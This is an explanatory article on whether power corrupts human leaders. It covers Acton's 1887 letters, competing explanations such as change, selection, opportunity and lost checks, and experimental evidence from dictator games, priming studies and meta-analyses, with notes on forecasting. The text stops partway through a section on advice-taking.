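# Does power corrupt? The evidence, and how to allow for it when forecasting what powerful people will do

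## What does it mean to say that power corrupts?

"Power corrupts" means that people who gain power over others behave worse than they would have without it. The idea is old in political thought, and audits, term limits and much else in modern government make more sense if it is at least partly true. For about fifty years psychologists and economists have also tried to test it, by giving people power in laboratories and by following politicians through their careers. Anyone who has to predict what a president or a chief executive will do needs to know whether the position makes that person likely to behave worse, and by how much.

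### Acton's letter

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, gave the claim its famous wording during a quarrel over a book review. He had reviewed two volumes of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. In his covering letter, Acton called the review "the work of an enemy", according to the appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*. The two men then argued in the letters of April 1887 that make up the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

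Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied that popes from Innocent III onwards had set up the Inquisition, with its own tribunal and code of law, and that one might as well call the French Terrorists tolerant. Their underlying disagreement was about method. Creighton thought historians should make allowances for people in authority. Acton wrote back, "If there is any presumption it is the other way against holders of power", and he wanted the presumption to grow with the power. Two sentences later he wrote the famous line, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

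People often drop "tends to" from Acton's sentence, which changes the claim, because a tendency allows for exceptions. His presumption against powerful people is a starting point that evidence about a particular ruler can change, close to what a forecaster would now call a prior. His claim about absolute power has no such hedge, and it is much harder to test because few people have held anything like absolute power.

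In his reply, Creighton conceded that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of ordinary men. But he thought of them as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institutions they represented. So the two historians largely agreed about how rulers behave, but disagreed about why and about how much to blame them.

### Power, wealth and status

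In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of psychological and management research, Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis define power as having the means and the discretion to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. Discretion is the range of options the holder is free to choose from. A prison governor who must follow a rulebook on every point has the means but little discretion. A newspaper columnist has plenty of discretion over what to write but no means of making anyone do anything.

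Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky, in *Social Hierarchy* (2008), define power more narrowly, as asymmetric control over resources that other people value. On this definition, power depends on what other people want and what alternatives they have. A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over employees who want a place, and less power over them if they can find similar work elsewhere. Sturm and Antonakis object that this definition is too narrow, because in a country where men may vote and women may not, men can impose their will on women without controlling any particular woman's resources. Their wider definition also covers rulers who never meet most of the people their decisions affect, which is often the case that matters for forecasting.

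Wealth is what a person owns, and status is the respect others give them. Both tend to accompany power, but neither has to. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Class, Status, Party*, gave the example of the American party "Boss", who holds power and knowingly gives up social honour. Magee and Galinsky describe the reverse, a much-admired person who does badly in negotiations because they have nothing to bargain with except other people's admiration. A lottery winner who lives quietly on the interest has wealth but hardly any power.

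Power, status and wealth need to be kept apart because they may affect conduct differently. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen in which status was associated with fairer treatment of others and power with less fair treatment. Wealth may have neither effect. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* found no evidence that people of higher social class behave less ethically. That finding doesn't refute Acton, because class is not the same thing as power.

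### What counts as corruption

Political scientists usually use "corruption" to mean the use of public office for private gain. Brian Klaas, a political scientist who interviewed more than 500 people for a book on the subject, uses the word more loosely in Sean Carroll's interview *Brian Klaas on Power and the Temptation of Corruption* to mean "powerful people doing bad things". The usual meaning leaves out a boss who terrorises the staff, or a ruler who takes nothing for himself but blunders into a disastrous war because he has stopped listening. Klaas's meaning covers both but doesn't specify how the bad conduct is related to the power.

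A workable definition lies between them. Corruption is conduct in power that serves the holder at other people's expense, or that harms them because the holder judges badly. One can occur without the other, since an unselfish minister may still grow overconfident. "Power corrupts" then means that power makes such conduct more likely.

The corrupting effect of power is hard to measure because powerful people can look more corrupted than they are. Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022), a summary of Klaas's book, lists several reasons. Leaders sometimes have only bad options and choose the least bad. Some were crooked from the start and have become more skilled at it, so counting their misdeeds makes them seem to have got worse. People also watch leaders more closely. They seem to judge leaders more harshly too: in *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, 2,110 Americans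 each read about an unethical act by a person of high or low social status, and on average they rated the acts less acceptable and more harmful when the person had high status. Counts of scandals reflect all of these effects. Experimenters can avoid some of them by setting the standard in advance, for instance by asking people how a leader ought to share money and then watching what they do as leaders.

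### Four explanations

Suppose a restaurant promotes a waiter to manager. She divides the pooled tips among the staff, and six months later it comes out that she has been keeping too much for herself. Four quite different explanations fit these facts.

- Change: holding power altered her motives or her judgement. She used to think an equal split was fair, and after months of people deferring to her she feels that she deserves more.
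- Selection: people who seek or win power differed from others beforehand. She was always grasping, and the tip jar was part of why she wanted the job.
- Opportunity: the same person does more harm because power offers more to gain. She would always have pocketed a large enough sum, and a waiter never handles one.
- Lost checks: the same person behaves worse because nobody can see, refuse or punish the conduct. The waiters used to count the money together. Now she counts it alone, and anyone who complains depends on her for shifts.

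A rough inequality shows how these differ. Suppose she takes the money when G > c + qL, where G is the gain, c is the sum it would take to overcome her conscience, q is the chance of being caught, and L is what she would then lose. If c is £300, q is one half and L is £400, her threshold is £500, so as manager she doesn't take the £350 she could. Change could lower c to £100 and the threshold to £300, and she would take the £350. Lost checks could instead lower q to one in ten and the threshold to £340, and she would again take the £350. Opportunity could leave the threshold at £500 but raise the sum on offer to £600, which she would take.

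If the explanation is selection, c was £100 all along. Nobody could have known, because no waiter ever had the chance to take £300. Clean records generally have this problem, because a person who has never faced a serious temptation has shown very little by resisting small ones.

All four stories appear in the letters of 1887. Acton thought that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence but no authority, which looks like selection. He thought authority then corrupts them further, which is change. He also wrote that "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility", which is about missing checks. Creighton's appeal to temptation is the opportunity story. Blame also depends on which story is right. In a passage reproduced by Eliohs, an online library of writings on history, the historian Herbert Butterfield pointed out that Acton's maxim could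 excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one, since a ruler corrupted by the office is partly its victim.

Modern writers still run the explanations together. The review article *On power and its corrupting effects* puts feelings of entitlement, which belong to change, in the same paragraph as the favours that powerful people can do one another, which belong to opportunity. But the four make different predictions:

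| Explanation | If chance decides who gets power | If the holder later loses it | If others can see the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Holders act worse than the rest, perhaps increasingly so | Worse conduct lingers for a while | Some improvement; poor judgement remains |
| Selection | No gap between holders and the rest | Former holders still act worse whenever they get the chance | The same people look for hidden routes |
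| Opportunity | Holders do more harm at once, in step with the stakes | The harm stops | Little improvement unless exposure costs them something |
| Lost checks | Holders act worse only where power also shields them | Conduct recovers | Large improvement |

These explanations are hard to separate in practice. If power changes only people's state of mind while they hold it, the effect will end when they lose power, and it will look the same as if power had only given them opportunities. The explanations can also combine. Sturm and Antonakis describe experiments by Serena Chen and colleagues in which power made people who cared about others' needs more generous, and people who kept a tally of favours more selfish. On that view, power mostly frees people to act on the character they already have, and an average over everybody could hide large effects in both directions.

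Real cases rarely involve only one row of the table. Klaas's *Corruptible* contrasts King Leopold II's reforms in Belgium, where he "faced accountability and oversight", in the words of Publishers Weekly's review, with his brutal rule in the Congo, where he faced almost none. Selection can't account for the difference, because the same man ruled both places. This makes it a good example of lost checks, but two other differences could also explain the contrast. The Congo offered him far more to take, and he plainly did not regard the people there as he regarded Belgians.

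### Why a forecaster needs to know which is at work

The right way to forecast what the restaurant manager will do at her next job depends on the explanation. If power changed her, her conduct as a waiter is a poor guide, and the forecast should get worse the longer she is in charge. If selection is the only cause, her own record already reflects it, provided that the record includes some real temptations, and lowering the forecast again because she is a manager would count the same fact twice. (It would still be right to expect somewhat worse conduct from a manager about whom nothing is known than from a random member of the public.) If the cause is opportunity, the forecast depends on the size of the tip pool in the new place, and if it is lost checks, on who else counts the money. The forecaster therefore needs to work out which explanation applies before deciding the size of any correction.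 Corrections are usually easiest to add up in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1-p) for a probability p.

The remedies differ too. Choosing managers by lot would address selection but not change. Rotating them every year might limit change, and having a second person at the count would restore a check. Klaas makes a similar point to Carroll, that reminding leaders of their responsibilities may work on most people but won't work on a psychopath, so we need to know the cause before choosing a remedy.

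### How researchers try to tell them apart

Some experiments assign power at random. Economists often use the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum of money between himself and others who have no say, and they can vary how many people he controls or how tempting his options are. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their behavior comes from the power rather than from the kind of people who get it. That difference alone doesn't show whether power changed the players or just gave them more to take.

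Many psychologists have used power priming, which makes people feel powerful without giving them any power, typically by having them write about a time when they had it. Sturm and Antonakis sharply criticize this method. Participants who have just written about having power can guess the topic of the study and act as they think powerful people do, whereas those who wrote about what they did yesterday get no such cue. Sturm and Antonakis recommend giving people real power over real money, which helps, although an hour of power in a laboratory is still very different from ten years as a ruler.

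Close elections come close to assigning office at random. Researchers can compare candidates who won with, say, 50.2 per cent of the vote with those who lost with 49.8. Luck plays a large part in such narrow results, so the two groups should be alike except that one holds office. A landslide winner may differ from the loser in many other ways, which weakens cruder comparisons such as one that Klaas mentions in his own summary of *Corruptible*, where presidents and prime ministers died 4.4 years earlier on average than the opponents they beat. We can't use close elections to learn about people who never stand, or to separate changes in the person from the opportunities that come with office.

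When power isn't won by a vote, researchers can follow people before and after they gain it and compare them with matched peers, who looked similar beforehand but did not gain it. Suppose new managers' expense claims rise from £100 to £160 a month, while their matched peers' claims rise from £100 to £120. The estimated effect of becoming a manager is the extra £40 a month. The method's weakness is that researchers can match people on age and salary, but the data rarely include ambition, which may be what got the managers promoted.

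To compare results from such different studies, researchers convert them into an effect size, g, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If people with power keep £60 of a £100 pot on average, people without it keep £50, and the standard deviation is £20, then g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the amounts kept follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average power-holder keeps more money than about 69 per cent of the people without power do, so the two groups still overlap a great deal.

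A modest g can matter more at the extremes. In the same example, about 2.3 per cent of people without power would keep more than £90, against about 6.7 per cent of those with it, nearly three times as many. The acts that forecasters worry about most are usually rare and extreme. These figures assume that power shifts the whole curve evenly, and a study of students dividing £100 provides little evidence on whether the extremes shift as much as the middle.

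## Do people given power in an experiment take more for themselves?

David Kipnis, a psychologist at Temple University, published one of the first experiments on this question in 1972 as *Does power corrupt?* He made 28 students managers in a simulated company, each with a team of workers they never met. Half the managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or sack them. The rest had only their title and persuasion. The workers were fictitious, and Kipnis gave every manager the same satisfactory output figures, so the workers' performance can't explain any difference in how the two groups of managers saw them.

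The managers with power tried harder to influence their workers and thought less of their work. They credited it to their own orders rather than to the workers' wish to do well, and they were less keen to meet the workers socially. Kipnis studied how managers saw and handled their subordinates, not whether they took more money for themselves. Some of the managers' views may also have been fair inferences, since a manager who has just threatened to dock someone's pay has reason to think the threat worked. The groups were also very small, with about fourteen people in each.

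The Stanford prison experiment is much more famous but is much worse evidence. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford, built a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned about two dozen male students to be guards or prisoners. The guards harassed and humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners broke down, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He concluded that the situation had made ordinary young men cruel.

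Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, later went through the archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and had not told the guards that they were subjects themselves. A guard who bullied a prisoner may therefore have thought he was doing the job Zimbardo was paying him for. The guards invented many of the humiliations themselves, but Zimbardo had no comparison group of guards with the same power and no instructions, so nobody can tell how much the power affected their behaviour.

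*Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland, 2007) points to another problem, the way volunteers were recruited. Carnahan and McFarland advertised for volunteers twice, once for a study of "prison life" and once without those words. People who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness and narcissism and lower on empathy. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only divides up the people who volunteer.

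### Acting the part

Participants at Stanford probably worked out how the experimenter hoped they would behave and behaved that way, which psychologists call a "demand effect". Sturm and Antonakis argue that a milder version affects power priming and role-play, in which participants imagine being a supervisor or an employee.

Priming has another problem besides participants guessing the topic. People who have just written about themselves as powerful have begun a story, and they are inclined to finish it by acting as powerful people usually do in stories. Any difference between them and the comparison group then combines the effect of feeling powerful with the effect of knowing how such stories go. Random assignment can't separate the two effects, because the same group gets both.

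The usual checks don't help much. Researchers often count the references to power in the essays, but this confirms only that participants followed the instructions. Asking people whether they feel powerful gives away the topic if the question comes early, and if it comes late, they may answer to fit what they have already guessed. Sturm and Antonakis prefer subtler primes, such as seating people in a high-status person's chair, though they mention that other researchers dispute this kind of priming too. Much of what psychologists believe about power rests at least partly on people recalling or imagining it, including findings on overconfidence and the finding that feeling powerful makes people more selfish only if morality matters little to their self-image.

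Pressure from the experimenter doesn't spoil a comparison if it affects both groups equally. For example, if everyone in the study hears what a responsible leader would do, people with much power and people with little feel the same pressure, so it doesn't explain a difference between them.

### Giving leaders real money to take

Antonakis put this advice into practice with Bendahan, Zehnder and one other colleague in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. The others were followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Each leader saw only one version of the game and made one anonymous choice, which set the pay for themselves and their followers. The amounts are in points, and 100 points were worth $5.60.

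| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Harmful | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very harmful (some leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw neutral labels rather than words like "harmful". Bendahan and colleagues varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and either the first three options or all four. Compared with the default, either harmful option always gave the leader 5 points for every 6 that the followers lost in total.

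The predicted chance that a leader would choose a harmful option was 0.39 with one follower and three options. It was 0.61 with three followers and three options, 0.59 with one follower and four options, and 0.78 with three followers and four options. The increase from 0.39 to 0.78 is about 1.7 in log odds, which corresponds to an effect size (g) of roughly 0.9, large for this kind of research.

The acts were fairly mild. A leader who chose the harmful option took 60 points from other people to gain 50, so the group lost only 10 points, or 56 cents. Nearly four in ten leaders did this even with the least power on offer, so a lot of the taking was not caused by extra power.

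In a second study, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders over time. They first asked 270 students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the generous option and 3 per cent the harmful one, and everybody heard the result before play began. The final analysis covered 168 leaders, who each played 15 rounds. All started with one follower and three options. After five rounds, a random 72 received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received a very harmful option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

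The predicted chance of choosing harm in all five rounds of a stage rose from 0.20 to 0.25 and then to 0.39 among leaders who gained power, but stayed at about 0.14 among the others. Bendahan and colleagues also found that, among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option in the poll, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, against 19 per cent of those who gained power.

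That last comparison probably overstates the effect. The leaders who were about to gain power already chose the harmful option somewhat more often in the first stage, when everyone was playing the same game (the correlation was 0.17). This must be luck, since the assignment was random, but it affects any simple count of who avoided the harmful option. Bendahan and colleagues' main analysis tracks how each leader's choices grew worse over the stages, which removes most of this problem, and the effect of power remains.

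Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality questionnaire took less than low scorers at every stage, but found no sign that power raised their taking any more slowly. With only 168 leaders, the researchers could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Power also raised taking more in leaders with high testosterone, but that result needs repeating in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

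### A changed person or a better offer?

Bendahan and colleagues concluded that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives once they got a taste of power". Selection can't explain their results, because leaders were chosen by chance. Nor can a loss of checks on leaders, because nobody could identify or punish a leader in any version of the game. But the opportunity to take more can explain much of the results without any change in moral perspective.

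Their own model helps to show why. They write a leader's satisfaction as

U = L + l·x − d(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where L is the leader's starting pay, x is how far the leader goes in taking, l is the gain from each further step, and n is the most that other people regard as acceptable. The term d is the discomfort from each step beyond n, and it depends on the leader's power, p. Once past n, the leader keeps taking as long as l is greater than d. Bendahan and colleagues' hypothesis is that d falls as power rises, which is the change explanation written in algebra.

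The total loss was 60 points whether a leader had one follower or three, so a single follower lost 60 but each of three lost only 20. Most people would feel worse about taking 60 points from one person than 20 from each of three. If so, d is lower for every leader with three followers, even one whom power hasn't corrupted. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it's realistic, since an official who raids the treasury costs each taxpayer very little. That is a good reason to expect more taking from people who rule over many others, but it isn't evidence that ruling has changed them.

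They also considered and rejected keeping each follower's loss the same, because the leader's gain would then have to grow with the number of followers. That is true only if the ratio of gain to loss must stay fixed. An experimenter could instead keep the leader's gain at 50 and take 60 from each of three followers. The harmful choice would then be plainly worse, and if leaders with three followers still chose it more often than leaders with one, that would be hard to explain without some change in the leaders.

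What the fourth option shows depends on how conscience works. In the model, discomfort grows in proportion to the amount taken. A leader who won't take 50 points when a follower loses 60 should also refuse 150 when the follower loses 180, because the gain and the discomfort have both tripled. Any new takers would then be evidence that d had fallen. But perhaps people lose a fixed amount of self-respect when they break a norm, worth 100 points, say. That leader would refuse 50 and accept 150 without any change in character, just as the restaurant manager with a threshold of £500 would leave £350 alone and pocket £600.

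The second study gives weak evidence about which matters more. Adding two followers raised the chance of constant harm only from 0.20 to 0.25, which could plausibly be noise. The larger jump, to 0.39, came when the leaders received the bigger prize. Demand effects may have returned here, since a leader who has played ten rounds and then receives a new, greedier option may suspect that someone wants to see it used.

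Bendahan and colleagues themselves suggest a cleaner test. Every leader would have the same set of options for one follower, and some leaders would also get extra followers and extra options elsewhere. If those leaders started treating the original follower worse, the prize couldn't be the reason.

The result still matters because discretion is part of what power means, and people with more of it took more. But a forecaster who has already allowed for how much a powerful person stands to gain shouldn't use this experiment as a reason to expect still worse behavior from them.

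### The same game again

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019) used the same game at another European university, paying in euros, and added a test of moral reasoning. Leaders learned their role and options, then considered three dilemmas before making their choice in the game. One dilemma was whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. Leaders rated and ranked the considerations that mattered to them. Their score is the share of weight they gave to general principles of justice and welfare rather than to self-interest, approval or rules. The final analysis covered 149 leaders.

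These are the percentages of leaders who chose a harmful option in the two experiments:

| Version of the game | Bendahan and colleagues (predicted) | Giurge and colleagues (counted) |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39 | 24 (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61 | 26 (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59 | 53 (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78 | 47 (14 of 30) |

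In the later experiment, having a fourth option again had an effect, but having extra followers did not. The shift in log odds from the least power to the most was about 1.0, compared with 1.7 in the earlier experiment. The leaders in the later experiment had just been thinking about moral dilemmas, which may have made some of them behave better, but that doesn't explain why extra followers made a difference only in the earlier one.

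Among leaders with one follower and leaders with three, taken together, 25 per cent chose the harmful option when it was the worst available. When the very harmful option was also available, 22 per cent chose that and 29 per cent still chose the harmful one. So the rise came mostly from people taking the new, larger prize, as the opportunity explanation predicts. But if opportunity alone explained the results, people willing to take 50 points should have taken 150 instead, and no one should have chosen the harmful option. Perhaps that option looked moderate beside the very harmful one. Giurge and colleagues doubt this because so many leaders chose the largest prize, but other leaders may still have chosen the harmful option because it looked moderate.

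On moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, roughly half a standard deviation. This is the best sign of real change in either experiment, yet these leaders didn't take more. The fourth option increased how much leaders took but didn't change their moral reasoning. Giurge and colleagues found some statistical support for the idea that having more followers led to poorer moral reasoning, which led to more taking. But they call this suggestive, and the overall effect of the number of followers on taking was close to zero.

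The finding on options is fragile too. Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that people might have worked out who was who. When these leaders were included, the fourth option no longer had a statistically significant effect on how much leaders took. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders who can tell whom they are hurting may hold back, which is plausible, but 14 people are weak evidence for it.

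### Sharing and helping

People can keep information for themselves as well as money. Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019), in *When those who know do share*, ran five experiments with 1,305 people in all. Participants became managers or subordinates, mostly in an imaginary investment company, and then decided which clues to a buried treasure to share with others. The selfish choice was to withhold the important clues that nobody else had. Scholl and colleagues expected managers to do this more than subordinates.

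In Scholl and colleagues' first experiment, people given power withheld more, with a correlation of 0.24 between having power and withholding, but the comparison involved only 41 people. The correlation shrank to 0.14 and then 0.09 in the next two experiments. The researchers then ran two much larger replications, with plans registered in advance, and found correlations of -0.05 and -0.03, meaning that managers shared very slightly more. Across all five experiments the correlation was 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from about -0.06 to 0.12. Telling people to perform well as a group increased sharing by about as much for subordinates as for managers.

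This is a warning about small studies. It also complicates the criticism of role-play, because four of the five experiments asked people to imagine being a boss, and on average they did not act selfishly. They may have been playing a good manager. A demand effect pushes people towards what they think the experimenter expects, and people differ in what they expect of those in charge.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from experiments that made people feel more or less powerful and then measured helping, donating, cooperation and similar behaviour. A positive g means that people made to feel more powerful were more helpful. The estimate was -0.10 for experiments that gave people a role and -0.03 for those that had people recall or relive power, and zero is well inside both intervals. Published studies averaged -0.03 and unpublished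 ones -0.16, which are also close to zero.

Power can still matter in some experiments even though its average effect is zero. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary widely, both within and between papers. Their combined variance figures imply a standard deviation of nearly 0.7, so some experiments found strongly selfish effects and others strongly generous ones.

Visibility seemed to account for part of this. When others could see the act, powerful participants were much more helpful than powerless ones (g = 0.75). When nobody could see, they were less helpful (g = -0.37), though the interval just reaches zero. Visibility was unclear for 83 of the 106 effects, and the estimate for those was -0.11. This pattern could mean that powerful people are generous in public and mean in private, which would be useful in forecasting.

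But the part of this finding about unseen acts is shaky. Several rows in Zhu and colleagues' table of studies pair a negative effect with an entirely positive interval, which is impossible. One row gives -0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. Five of the 13 effects for unseen acts have this kind of mismatch. The plain average of the 13 is about -0.4 as printed, but about 0.14 if the intervals have the right sign and the effects have the wrong one. Someone may have reversed the sign in one column and forgotten the other, but the table alone doesn't show which column is correct.

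The rows for visible acts have no such errors, but all ten effects come from four papers. Two of these, one unpublished and one published, have identical sample sizes and may report the same data. They also contain the three largest effects. The six effects from the other two papers average about 0.6, so powerful people probably do help more when someone is watching, but by less than 0.75. A powerful person's public generosity is therefore rather weak evidence about what they do when no one is watching.

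Newer work doesn't settle what happens in private either. In one study from *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), 150 people played an anonymous dictator game. Those who felt more powerful gave away more, and those who felt they had more status gave less. This runs against Blader and Chen's work, which linked status with fair treatment and power with unfair treatment. But the study measured people's own sense of power, and secure, generous people may simply feel more powerful.

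Two smaller sets of experiments suggest that the effects of power depend on how people get it and what comes with it. In *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful*, an experiment with 142 people varied power and status separately. Powerful participants helped less if they lacked status, whereas status made no such difference to participants without power. In *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025), an experiment with 199 people found that holding power made them more grateful, which made them more willing to return favours. Returning favours counts as prosocial in a laboratory, but it may lead to cronyism in a government ministry.

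### Power over others and control over one's own life

One reason for such mixed results may be that a high position gives people both power over others and more control over their own lives. Kipnis suspected that this feeling of being in control made people behave worse. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, argue the opposite, that control over one's own life makes people behave better.

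In a survey, 793 adults in Poland reported how much power they had over others, how much control they had over their own lives, and how readily they got into arguments. People who reported more power over others also tended to report more control over their lives (the correlation was 0.44). Personal control alone was unrelated to verbal aggression. But among people with equal power over others, those with more control over their own lives were less aggressive (a standardised coefficient of -0.20), and among people with equal control, those with more power over others were more aggressive (0.28).

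Statisticians call this suppression. Two causes that usually occur together but have opposite effects can hide each other, so that a study of "high position" as a whole finds little effect. Cislak and colleagues found the same pattern for willingness to exploit others in a survey of 445 American employees, measured with statements such as "It doesn't bother me to benefit at someone else's expense". The coefficients were smaller, at 0.14 and -0.11, and the one for control was only marginally significant. In a third survey, of 557 Polish employees from assistants to top managers, rank again had opposite effects through the two routes.

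If Cislak and colleagues are right, a founder who wants to be left alone to run a company is a better risk than one who wants to run other people's lives, even though both may end up in the same job. But their surveys can't establish that. People described their own aggression and selfishness, and power and control together explained only a small part of the differences between them in an analysis that included gender. The researchers also didn't assign power at random, and people who enjoy a fight may be more likely to notice or exaggerate their power over others. The dictator game doesn't separate power over others from control over one's own outcomes, because every leader in it has complete control over their own pay. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give some participants a free choice about their own pay and no say over anyone else's, then watch how they treat people when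 they get the chance.

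## Does power make judgement worse?

Leaders can do great harm without taking anything for themselves, by being too sure of a bad plan or by ignoring someone who could have told them it was bad. Many psychologists think power makes such mistakes more likely, and much of their research starts from a single theory of how this happens.

### From freedom to feeling to action

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory of power in 2003. It builds on an older idea that people have one mental system for pursuing rewards ("approach") and another for avoiding danger ("inhibition"). Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* summarises the theory as follows. Powerful people have more resources, and fewer people can stop or punish them, so they pay more attention to rewards, feel better, and rely more on quick, automatic thinking. As a result,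 they act more freely and more in line with their own character. People with little power face more threats, so they watch for danger, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back.

Keltner and colleagues predicted that powerful people would interrupt and tease more, eat more messily and be quicker to take a second helping. They also expected them to stereotype others more and misjudge what others think. These tendencies should weaken, they argued, when powerful people have to account for what they do or might lose their position.

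Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at Arizona State University, led the first meta-analysis of the whole chain, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025). Sabey and colleagues combined 1,712 effects from 432 manuscripts, with 269,534 participants. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well, and that power is linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition, meaning that it makes people bolder more than it makes them less careful.

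Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled a smaller set of 154 papers to measure the strength of the last link, from power to behaviour.

| Behaviour | Examples | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive approach | Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 0.21 |
| Harmful approach | Dishonesty, aggression, serving oneself | 0.19 |
| Constructive inhibition | Helping, altruism | -0.07 |
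| Harmful inhibition | Silence, withdrawal, compliance | -0.24 |

A correlation of 0.2 is modest. If both power and boldness follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of people with above-average power would also be bolder than average, against 43 per cent of the rest. The first two rows show that power went with speaking up about as strongly as with lying and bullying. Sabey similarly compares power to caffeine in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, because it strengthens whatever was already there. These correlations come partly from surveys, though, so they may partly reflect bold people being better at getting power.

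Sabey and colleagues also asked whether power affects behaviour mainly through thoughts or through feelings. The usual method is to multiply power's effect on a thought or feeling by the effect of that thought or feeling on behaviour. With made-up numbers, if power raises good feelings by 0.3 and good feelings raise boldness by 0.4, the indirect effect through feelings is 0.12. If power changes thinking by 0.2 and thinking changes boldness by 0.1, the indirect effect through thoughts is 0.02. Sabey and colleagues found that feelings accounted for most of the indirect effect. Powerful people reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, and less fear and distress, and those feelings predicted behaviour better than their thoughts did.

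This doesn't prove that feelings come first, because acting boldly can also make people feel good. Such a comparison may also be biased towards feelings, since a short questionnaire can measure happiness fairly well, but careful thinking is much harder to measure.

Feeling powerful may matter more than being powerful. In Wei and Jiao's data, felt power accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in approach behaviour that felt and actual power together explained. As they expected, they also found that a high position goes with slightly more caution once felt power is held constant. But they counted recall exercises and role-play as felt power, so the problems with those methods affect this comparison too.

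### Too sure of themselves

In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, Nathanael Fast and three colleagues reported five experiments in which feeling powerful led people to make overconfident decisions that lost them money. Three experiments used recall, one measured people's power at work, and one assigned people to roles with more or less power. According to the abstract, the sense of power explained the effect in the third experiment, but mood did not. This fits badly with the finding that feelings explain most of power's effects, unless the sense of power itself counts as a feeling. In the fourth experiment, people with power at work were no more overconfident than others unless something had brought their power to mind.

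Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested a related claim in Germany. They randomly assigned 163 people, nearly all students, to imagine either choosing a flatmate for a large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood things such as how a zipper works or how to cook pasta. They also wrote explanations, which five trained judges rated on the same scale.

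| Group | Own rating beforehand | Judges' rating of the explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, high power | 2.61 | 2.14 | 0.47 |
| Devices, low power | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| Procedures, high power | 4.43 | 3.88 | 0.55 |
| Procedures, low power | 4.24 | 4.20 | 0.04 |

Körner and colleagues conclude that power led to overconfidence, and the gap between people's ratings of themselves and the judges' ratings was larger in the high-power group. But the two groups rated themselves almost equally. Roughly 70 per cent of the difference arose because people in the high-power group wrote worse explanations. Perhaps they tried less hard. That would still be a fault in a leader, but a different one from overconfidence, and it would need a different remedy. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison with the judges' ratings in advance.

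The second experiment, with 202 people, manipulated feelings of power very strongly. Those who imagined running a student consultancy felt more powerful than those who imagined begging it for a job, by more than two standard deviations. But power made no difference to how much people overrated their understanding. This time the best performers could win vouchers, and Körner and colleagues wondered whether the prize had made the powerful group try harder. So their third study, of 242 people, offered no prize and measured how powerful people generally felt. It also found no link between power and overrating one's understanding.

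The evidence for overconfidence is therefore mixed. Fast's five experiments gave consistent results, but one team ran them all, and only the first study in the newer German work supports them.

### Ignoring advice

One measure of advice-taking is how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Suppose a manager guesses that a project will cost £100m, an adviser says £140m, and the manager settles on £110m. She has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight she put on the advice is 0.25.

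*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice, and their greater confidence seemed to explain part of this. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In the second, people did an advice-taking task and reported how powerful and confident they felt. The last two manipulated power, and in the final one people with more power were also less accurate.

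Simple arithmetic shows why accuracy suffers. If the manager and the adviser each have a typical error of £10m, and their errors are unrelated, putting a weight of w on the advice gives a typical error of

£10m × √((1 − w)² + w²)

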